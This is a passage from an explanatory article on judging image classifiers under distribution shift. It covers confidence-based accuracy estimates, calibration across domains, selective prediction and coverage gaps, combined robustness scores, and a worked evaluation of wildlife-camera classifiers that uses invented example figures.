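The singular values measure how far the rows of the table extend in separate directions. Their sum, the nuclear norm, is large when the rows are confident and differ from one another. With three images and three classes, for example:

| Predictions | Mean confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A different class for each image, at 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
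| The same class for every image, at 100% | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| A third for every class on every image | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Deng and colleagues tested how well such scores track a single classifier's accuracy across many shifted test sets. On average, a linear fit using the nuclear norm accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 86% to 89% for mean confidence, DoC and the threshold method. The difference was largest for ConvNeXt on ImageNet-C, where the nuclear norm accounted for 97%, the threshold method for 41% and the other two for 54%.

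These figures measure how closely each score tracks accuracy, not how many percentage points its accuracy estimate is off by. The nuclear norm isn't an accuracy, so a developer needs labelled test sets, such as corrupted copies of ordinary images, to fit a conversion from the norm to accuracy.

The score also assumes that the new images contain a variety of classes. Images from a wildlife camera that photographs mostly deer would give a low spread even if the classifier labelled every one correctly. When Deng and colleagues made the rarest class less than 0.4 times as common as the most frequent one, the nuclear norm became less reliable, while mean confidence and DoC still tracked accuracy well.

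### ODP-Bench's comparison

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these methods on 29 shifted datasets (27 of images and two of text), using 1,444 trained models. It tested how well each method ranked the models by their accuracy on the shifted data. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means that the method tends to rank worse models above better ones.

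| Shifted images | Threshold | DoC | Nuclear norm | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-C, highest severity | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| NICO++ (objects in new surroundings) | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
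| Camelyon17 (tissue from a new hospital) | 0.30 | −0.51 | 0.63 | −0.64 |
| Waterbirds, water birds on land | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays), worst group | 0.05 | −0.75 | 0.33 | −0.53 |

Most methods did well on corrupted images, which earlier studies had used most often. Agreement and the threshold method also did well on many natural shifts, but no method was reliable in every case.

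Test accuracy alone predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and the threshold method, DoC and agreement all use test accuracy, so their near-perfect rankings there are less impressive than they look. In Deng and colleagues' ranking test on ImageNetV2, mean confidence, which doesn't use test accuracy, had a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.99 for the threshold method.

The two studies also got different results for the nuclear norm, which had a correlation of 0.94 on ImageNetV2 in Deng and colleagues' test but only 0.26 in ODP-Bench. They used different collections of ImageNet classifiers, which may explain the gap. Training techniques such as label smoothing lower a network's confidence without making it less accurate, so a score based on raw probabilities may misrank networks that were trained differently. Neither study tests this explanation.

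Yu and colleagues attribute the failures on Waterbirds, CheXpert and CelebA largely to spurious cues. In the training images of CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, most blond people are women. Networks trained on these images tend to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence, so confidence can't reveal this kind of error.

For these three datasets, Yu and colleagues tested only on the worst group, so every image had the same label, which could by itself disrupt some methods. As a control, they tested single classes of a different dataset, which has no strong spurious cue. The threshold method's correlations there were between 0.74 and 0.88, which supports their explanation. However, they tested only 30 models on each of the three difficult datasets, so a correlation of 0.2 is compatible with no relation.

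Agreement doesn't seem to depend on calibration. It ranked models better on microscope images of cells (0.98) than on ImageNet-R (0.93), although calibration was much worse on the cell images.

When developers have no labels from the new source, they can also correct confidence using an estimate of accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, Penso (2025) estimates accuracy on the new source from the classifier's accuracy on its training source and the difference between the two sets of images, then adjusts confidence to match that estimate. The corrected confidence isn't independent evidence of accuracy, because any error in the estimate also affects it.

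### Calibration in several places at once

So far, confidence has been used to estimate accuracy on one set of new images. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, ask whether calibration can show that a classifier doesn't rely on spurious cues. Suppose a classifier gives each patient in a group a 90% probability of being ill. If 85% of such patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the features behind that prediction are probably related to illness differently in the two hospitals. Pooling the hospitals' data could hide this difference, because the average may still be 90%.

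Their condition is therefore that the classifier is calibrated in every training domain e, such as a hospital or a camera. For a yes-or-no label and every output c,

P(y = 1 | f(x) = c, domain e) = c

If a classifier meets this condition, a given output corresponds to the same label probability in every training domain. Wald and colleagues also prove a converse. If each output corresponds to the same label probability in every domain but doesn't equal that probability, a single correction can calibrate the classifier in all the domains without raising its squared error in any of them.

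A stronger theorem shows when calibration rules out spurious features altogether. It assumes that:

- the label has two values, and the share of each is the same in every domain;
- the features follow normal distributions within each class, and only the spurious ones change between domains;
- the classifier applies a weighted sum to the features;
- there are more than twice as many training domains as spurious features, and the domains differ enough from one another.

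A classifier that is calibrated in all of these domains must then give zero weight to every spurious feature. It will also be calibrated in any new domain of the same kind.

The last assumption is hard to meet, because ten spurious features would require at least 21 domains and photographs may contain many more than ten. The link between spurious features and labels must also differ in strength between domains. If 95% of cows stand on grass and 95% of camels on sand in one place, but only 70% of each do in another, a classifier that uses only the background is right 95% of the time in the first place and 70% in the second. No single confidence level can match both accuracies. But if the figure is 95% in both places, the same classifier can be calibrated in both and still fail in a third place where most cows stand on sand and most camels on grass.

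The theorem also assumes unlimited data, and Wald and colleagues treat it as motivation for their method rather than a full justification. Calibration is not enough without accuracy, because a classifier that ignores the image can still be well calibrated.

Wald and colleagues trained 100 models with each of three methods on handwritten digits whose colours correlated with the label, then tested them on digits with that correlation reversed. Average expected calibration error (ECE) across the training domains had a correlation of −0.92 with test accuracy, so better calibrated models tended to generalise better. This is strong evidence that calibration can show how well a classifier generalises, but the experiment tested only one known cue, which the researchers had built in.

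They also added a training penalty for miscalibration in each domain. On satellite images, the penalty raised accuracy in the worst unseen region from 32.6% to 44.2%. On tissue slides from a new hospital, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 75.8%, but accuracy with standard training varied by 14 points between runs. These gains support training for calibration in several domains, but they don't show how well calibration would predict the performance of an existing classifier.

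### When a classifier can decline to answer

Confidence also matters when a system can pass difficult images to a person. In selective prediction, the classifier labels an image only if a score, usually its confidence, is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of images it labels, and selective risk is the error rate on those images. If it labels 800 of 1,000 images and gets 40 of them wrong, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 5%.

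Coverage can differ between groups. If the 1,000 images include 300 with unusual backgrounds and the classifier answers only 180 of those, coverage in that group is 60%. The coverage gap is the overall coverage minus that of the least covered group, here 80% minus 60%, or 20 points.

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, measured these gaps for two CLIP models and SigLIP, a similar image–text model. They compared the margin, which is the difference between the two highest class scores, with the maximum logit, which is the highest class score. Class scores of 25 and 22 give the same margin as 21 and 18 but a higher maximum logit, because the image fits the class descriptions better overall. With only two classes, the margin ranks images in the same order as softmax confidence.

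The table gives results for thresholds set so that the classifier answers on about 80% of images. Each cell shows the result for the margin first and the maximum logit second. The Waterbirds groups combine the type of bird with the background, and the NICO++ groups are six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light.

| Dataset and model | Coverage gap (points) | Error on answered images | Error in the worst group |
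|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, OpenAI CLIP | 13.3 → 4.2 | 9.8% → 12.2% | 28.1% → 26.1% |
| Waterbirds, LAION CLIP | 22.0 → 4.0 | 7.3% → 9.2% | 25.7% → 25.4% |
| Waterbirds, SigLIP | 15.6 → 6.2 | 1.5% → 3.0% | 5.3% → 7.1% |
| NICO++, OpenAI CLIP | 6.1 → 6.4 | 6.6% → 10.9% | 11.3% → 16.7% |
| NICO++, LAION CLIP | 7.3 → 4.7 | 5.2% → 9.3% | 8.8% → 15.4% |
| NICO++, SigLIP | 9.6 → 5.3 | 1.9% → 5.8% | 2.6% → 9.1% |

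On Waterbirds, the margin tended to be lower for birds on unusual backgrounds, even when the classifier was right. To isolate the effect of the background, Sahoo and colleagues pasted the same birds onto different scenes at the same size and position. For the main set of text descriptions, switching between land and water backgrounds changed the margin 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another scene of the same type. The type of background therefore affects confidence, though any change of scene does too.

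The maximum logit narrowed the gaps on Waterbirds but let through more errors overall. On NICO++, it raised the error rate in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points for all three models. Adding random noise to a score also makes coverage more equal, by making refusals more arbitrary, and Sahoo and colleagues used this as a baseline. The maximum logit beat this baseline on Waterbirds, but for OpenAI's CLIP on NICO++, a noisy margin did at least as well as the maximum logit on both coverage gap and overall error.

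A more accurate model doesn't necessarily have a smaller coverage gap. A larger OpenAI CLIP model raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.5% to 95.0%, but the margin's coverage gap grew from 13.3 to 31.8 points. For the LAION models, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 93.4% and the gap shrank from 22.0 to 9.1 points.

A coverage gap is consistent with Wald and colleagues' argument. Calibration in every group requires a given confidence to mean the same accuracy in each group, but the scores can still be distributed differently, and then coverage will differ at some thresholds. A classifier that makes more mistakes on unusual backgrounds should be less confident on those images, and refusing more of them can be the right response.

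The error rates are more worrying. When the margin determined which images to answer, OpenAI's CLIP was wrong on 28.1% of the answered images in its worst Waterbirds group. A selection that ignored group but had the same overall coverage and error would have given 22.7%. The margin is therefore worse at filtering out errors in that group, as one might expect if the model relies on the background. Measuring calibration separately for each background would test Wald and colleagues' condition directly, but Sahoo and colleagues didn't do this.

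## Do the different measures agree?

The measures agree only partly. More accurate ImageNet classifiers tend to keep more of their accuracy on unusual images and rely less on the background. But their calibration is often no better, and some training methods raise one score while lowering another, so no single measure can replace the others.

### Nine scores for 326 classifiers

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, scored 326 ImageNet classifiers on nine properties:

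| Score | How it is computed |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of ImageNet validation images classified correctly |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy after two standard attacks, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Corruption robustness | Accuracy on ImageNet-C, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Out-of-domain robustness | The same ratio for five sets of sketches, silhouettes and other unusual renditions |
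| Calibration error | ECE, combined with a version computed class by class |
| Class balance | 1 minus the standard deviation of accuracy across classes, combined with the same figure for confidence |
| Object focus | 1 minus the background gap on ImageNet-9 |
| Shape bias | On images such as a cat with an elephant's skin, the share of "shape" answers among those that match either shape or texture |
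| Size | Number of parameters |

Most of the scores improved together. More accurate classifiers tended to have higher out-of-domain robustness, object focus and shape bias, and their accuracy varied less between classes. Object focus correlated strongly with every other score except calibration error. Calibration error had no clear relation to most other scores, although more accurate classifiers tended to be better calibrated.

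These correlations depend on which classifiers are compared. When Hesse and colleagues used a set of networks similar to that of an earlier study, adversarial robustness had a correlation of 0.65 with corruption robustness and 0.69 with out-of-domain robustness. Across all 326 classifiers, neither correlation was significant. Convolutional networks that resisted attacks better were less robust on the other two measures, while the opposite was true of transformers, so the two trends largely cancelled out.

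*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) also found that agreement depends on which networks are compared. Among its 1,000 top-ranked networks, accuracy on corrupted images was strongly correlated with expected calibration error (ECE), but for most kinds of corruption the correlation disappeared when the comparison included weaker networks. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) compared five measures on three datasets and found mostly low correlations, though robustness to distribution shift and calibration were positively correlated on all three.

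Scores on different robustness tests have something in common besides their link to accuracy. Djolonga and colleagues took the scores of 39 models on eight robustness datasets and subtracted the scores predicted from ImageNet accuracy. They found only one shared pattern in the remainders that was stronger than expected by chance, but with so few models, they could have missed weaker ones.

Other measures do little to improve on test accuracy for predicting accuracy on shifted images. Wenzel and colleagues found that adversarial accuracy and log loss on ordinary images contributed almost nothing once test accuracy was accounted for. They found artificial corruptions only marginally useful and advise against using them as a substitute for real shifted images. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization* (Gavrikov, 2024) likewise concludes that the biases studied, such as shape bias,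 can't accurately predict how well a model generalises overall.

### What training changes

Hesse and colleagues also compared classifiers grouped by training method. Self-supervised pretraining, in the second row, means learning from images without labels.

| Training choice | Better | Worse or no better |
|---|---|---|
| More labelled images (ImageNet-21k) | Nearly all scores, especially accuracy, corruption robustness and calibration | Adversarial robustness of transformers |
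| Self-supervised pretraining, then training the whole network on ImageNet | Most scores | Calibration |
| Adversarial training | Adversarial and out-of-domain robustness, shape bias | Accuracy, class balance |
| Longer training | Adversarial robustness, calibration, shape bias | Corruption and out-of-domain robustness, class balance |
| Image–text training, with no further training on ImageNet | Out-of-domain robustness, class balance, shape bias | Accuracy, calibration, adversarial and corruption robustness |

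The first two choices come closest to improving everything at once. Their effects are hard to separate because self-supervised networks are usually trained on more images too. Results also differed between training only the last layer of a self-supervised network and training all of it. With only the last layer trained, most scores were worse than for ordinary supervised networks, but calibration was better.

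### How dividing by accuracy changes a ranking

Because Hesse and colleagues divide each robustness score by ordinary accuracy, a classifier can have the higher score but get fewer of the shifted images right. Two of the classifiers in the study show this for out-of-domain robustness:

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Share kept | Accuracy on unusual renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, adversarially trained | 76% | 80% | 61% |
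| Hiera-B, self-supervised | 85% | 76% | 65% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The order reverses because ConvNeXt-B's ratio is only 5% higher than Hiera-B's, while its ordinary accuracy is 11% lower.

### Spratling's five kinds of test image

Spratling's benchmark combines ordinary, corrupted and adversarial images with two kinds that a classifier should refuse to label. One kind shows objects from classes the classifier was never taught, and the other shows nothing recognisable, such as random pixels or blobs. The classifier answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. This threshold is the same for all five kinds of image and is set so that the classifier accepts 95% of the ordinary images it classifies correctly.

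The score for each kind is the detection accuracy rate:

detection accuracy rate = (right answers given + wrong answers withheld) / all images

For images from outside the list of classes, every answer is wrong. The overall score is the average over the five kinds.

The score gives a classifier the same credit for withholding a wrong answer as for giving a right one. Suppose a classifier would label 900 of 1,000 ordinary images correctly if it answered every time, but it withholds 45 of those right answers and 60 of the 100 wrong ones. Its score is (855 + 60) / 1,000, or 91.5%, although it labels only 855 images correctly.

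Spratling tested classifiers that rank highly on RobustBench, a set of leaderboards that each use either adversarial or corrupted images. The table gives the detection accuracy rates, as percentages, for five of these classifiers.

| Classifier | Trained to resist | Ordinary | Corrupted | Adversarial | New classes | Unrecognisable | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Attacks | 93.5 | 88.7 | 82.8 | 73.5 | 48.5 | 77.4 |
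| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | Attacks | 80.4 | 72.7 | 64.0 | 42.9 | 5.9 | 53.2 |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT | Attacks | 76.0 | 72.3 | 58.9 | 34.2 | 60.1 | 60.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Corruption | 82.0 | 78.0 | 12.4 | 52.1 | 72.6 | 59.4 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | Attacks | 79.8 | 79.3 | 76.1 | 46.7 | 99.0 | 76.2 |

The CIFAR-100 WideResNet led its RobustBench leaderboard for resistance to attack, yet it confidently labelled about 94% of the unrecognisable images. An attacker could fool it with random images instead of carefully computed alterations. XCiT ranked ninth on that leaderboard but had the highest mean of the CIFAR-100 leaderboard models tested. The 77.4% in the first row was the best mean of any classifier in the study.

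### One score or a profile

These weaknesses went unnoticed because researchers who rank classifiers on one kind of image can keep improving that result without seeing worse results on other kinds. This is the starting point of the case for a single score. Spratling argues that a long list of separate results makes trade-offs hard to judge, while an average over many kinds of image identifies the training methods that help most overall. A developer who can deploy only one classifier has to weigh its strengths and weaknesses anyway, and a formula for the score at least makes the weights public.

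But a classifier can have a high average even if it does very badly at something important. Spratling trained a simple ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with PixMix, which mixes training photographs with other pictures. The model's mean of 64.6% was higher than that of every CIFAR-100 model from the leaderboards, though its rate on adversarial images was only 11.3%. Whether this matters depends on whether anyone has a reason to attack the classifier.

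A single score can also depend heavily on how researchers measure one of its parts. Hesse and colleagues combine their nine scores in the QUBA score, which measures how far a classifier is from the average one:

QUBA = Σᵢ wᵢ · (scoreᵢ − averageᵢ) / standard deviationᵢ, divided by Σᵢ wᵢ

Calibration error and size have their signs reversed because lower values are better. The three robustness scores have a weight of 1/3 each, object focus and shape bias have 1/2 each, and the other measures have 1 each, so the weights add up to 6. The best classifier, EVA02-B, scored 1.08.

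They then replaced their two attacks with AutoAttack, a stronger set. Almost all ordinary classifiers failed on nearly every image, so the average adversarial robustness fell from 0.20 to 0.04 and the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.03. An adversarially trained classifier with a robustness of 0.72 was then about 23 standard deviations above average. Adversarial robustness has a weight of only 1/3 out of a total of 6, but this still adds about 1.3 to the classifier's QUBA score. The new top five were all adversarially trained and had ordinary accuracies of 73% to 77%, compared with 85% to 88% for the old top five.

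Hesse and colleagues recommend adapting the weights to the user's needs. Separate scores make this easier to do sensibly. A developer can first reject any classifier that falls below a minimum on a property the task requires, then compare the rest by the errors that would do the most harm. If one classifier is at least as good as another on every relevant score, the developer can choose it without using weights.

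### A worked evaluation for a wildlife camera

A conservation group choosing a classifier to identify animals at sites where it has not yet installed cameras first has to decide how specific the labels must be, because this can reverse a ranking. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, compared classifiers on 20,212 British camera-trap images. When the test required exact species, a model adapted to British wildlife scored 88.8%, and the general European model DeepFaune scored 56.5%. DeepFaune's own labels are coarser and don't distinguish red squirrels from grey ones, so they wouldn't suit a survey of red squirrels. With those labels, DeepFaune scored 91.4% and the British model 88.8%, though the difference was within the margin of error.

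The group then chooses the factors most likely to change: the background, the animal's distance from the camera, and the light. It should also test the classifier on empty frames and species missing from the list of classes, since the cameras will record both. Adversarial images matter less here, unless poachers might try to fool the system.

Fixed cameras make good controls possible because they also take pictures with no animal in them. As a control, the group can cut out 1,000 animals and paste each onto an empty frame from its own camera. It then pastes the same animal, at the same size and position, onto an empty frame from a new camera, and repeats both versions with the animal at half its height. Pasting can't reproduce infrared night pictures, so the group scores real day and night photographs separately, although these will differ in more than the light.

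Here are invented results for two classifiers:

| Test images | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs, familiar cameras | 94% | 91% |
| Control composites | 88% | 86% |
| New background | 79% | 83% |
| Half the height | 80% | 79% |
| New background and half the height | 62% | 71% |

Classifier A loses 6 points from pasting alone, so the new background accounts for a drop of 9 points, not 15. If b animals are classified correctly only in the control and c only on the new background, the 95% margin on the drop is

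margin = 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 130, c = 40 and n = 1,000, the margin is 2.5 points. This is too narrow if the animals come from only a few cameras, because results for pictures from the same camera tend to be similar. With m animals per camera and a correlation of r between their results, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r). For 50 cameras with 20 animals each and r = 0.05, that factor is 1.4, which widens the margin to 3.5 points.

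Resampling whole cameras instead of single images accounts for this without a formula. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, used this method on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, none of which had contributed training data. A regional model identified the species in 90.1% of images, with an interval from 89.4% to 90.8%, while the global model SpeciesNet scored 53.0%. SpeciesNet named a species in only 57% of images and was right in about 93% of those. It usually gave a broader label in the rest, so a group that can use broader labels would rate it higher.

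In the invented example, small animals on new backgrounds are the worst group. Worst-group accuracy is 62% ± 4.2 points for classifier A and 71% ± 3.9 points for classifier B, with error margins that allow for images sharing cameras. The survey team should define these categories before seeing the results, and add others that matter to the survey, such as night photographs of its rarest species.

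Next, it fits a temperature for each classifier on labelled images from familiar cameras and measures calibration on other images from those cameras and on labelled images from several new ones:

| Classifier and cameras | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, familiar | 94% | 94% | 0.01 |
| A, new | 76% | 87% | 0.11 |
| B, familiar | 91% | 91% | 0.02 |
| B, new | 82% | 86% | 0.05 |

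Classifier A is better calibrated than the other classifier on familiar cameras but worse on new ones. If the group plans to accept confident answers without checking them, this could matter as much as the difference in accuracy. Classifiers can also be underconfident. *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026), which describes a classifier for African tropical forests, reports an ECE of 0.17 on its deployment tests because confidence was too low. With a fixed confidence threshold, people would then have to check many images that the classifier had identified correctly.

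The group should do its final check on labelled photographs from new cameras, and should not have used those photographs to choose a classifier, temperature or threshold. The photographs should also cover new camera models and other seasons, since *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) cautions that good results may not carry over to those either. The group should also search for duplicates of training images. In the British comparison, 4.8% of the candidate test images were already in the training archive, and Fergus removed every sequence that contained one.

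Adding cameras provides more information than taking extra pictures with the same ones. With r = 0.05, 2,000 photographs from 40 cameras provide about as much information as 580 independent images, while 2,000 from 100 cameras are equivalent to about 1,030. If classifier B still leads on these photographs, the group should choose it despite its lower test accuracy. If both classifiers do much worse than expected from the composites, the errors probably come from something missing in the composites, such as rain on the lens or animals half out of the frame.
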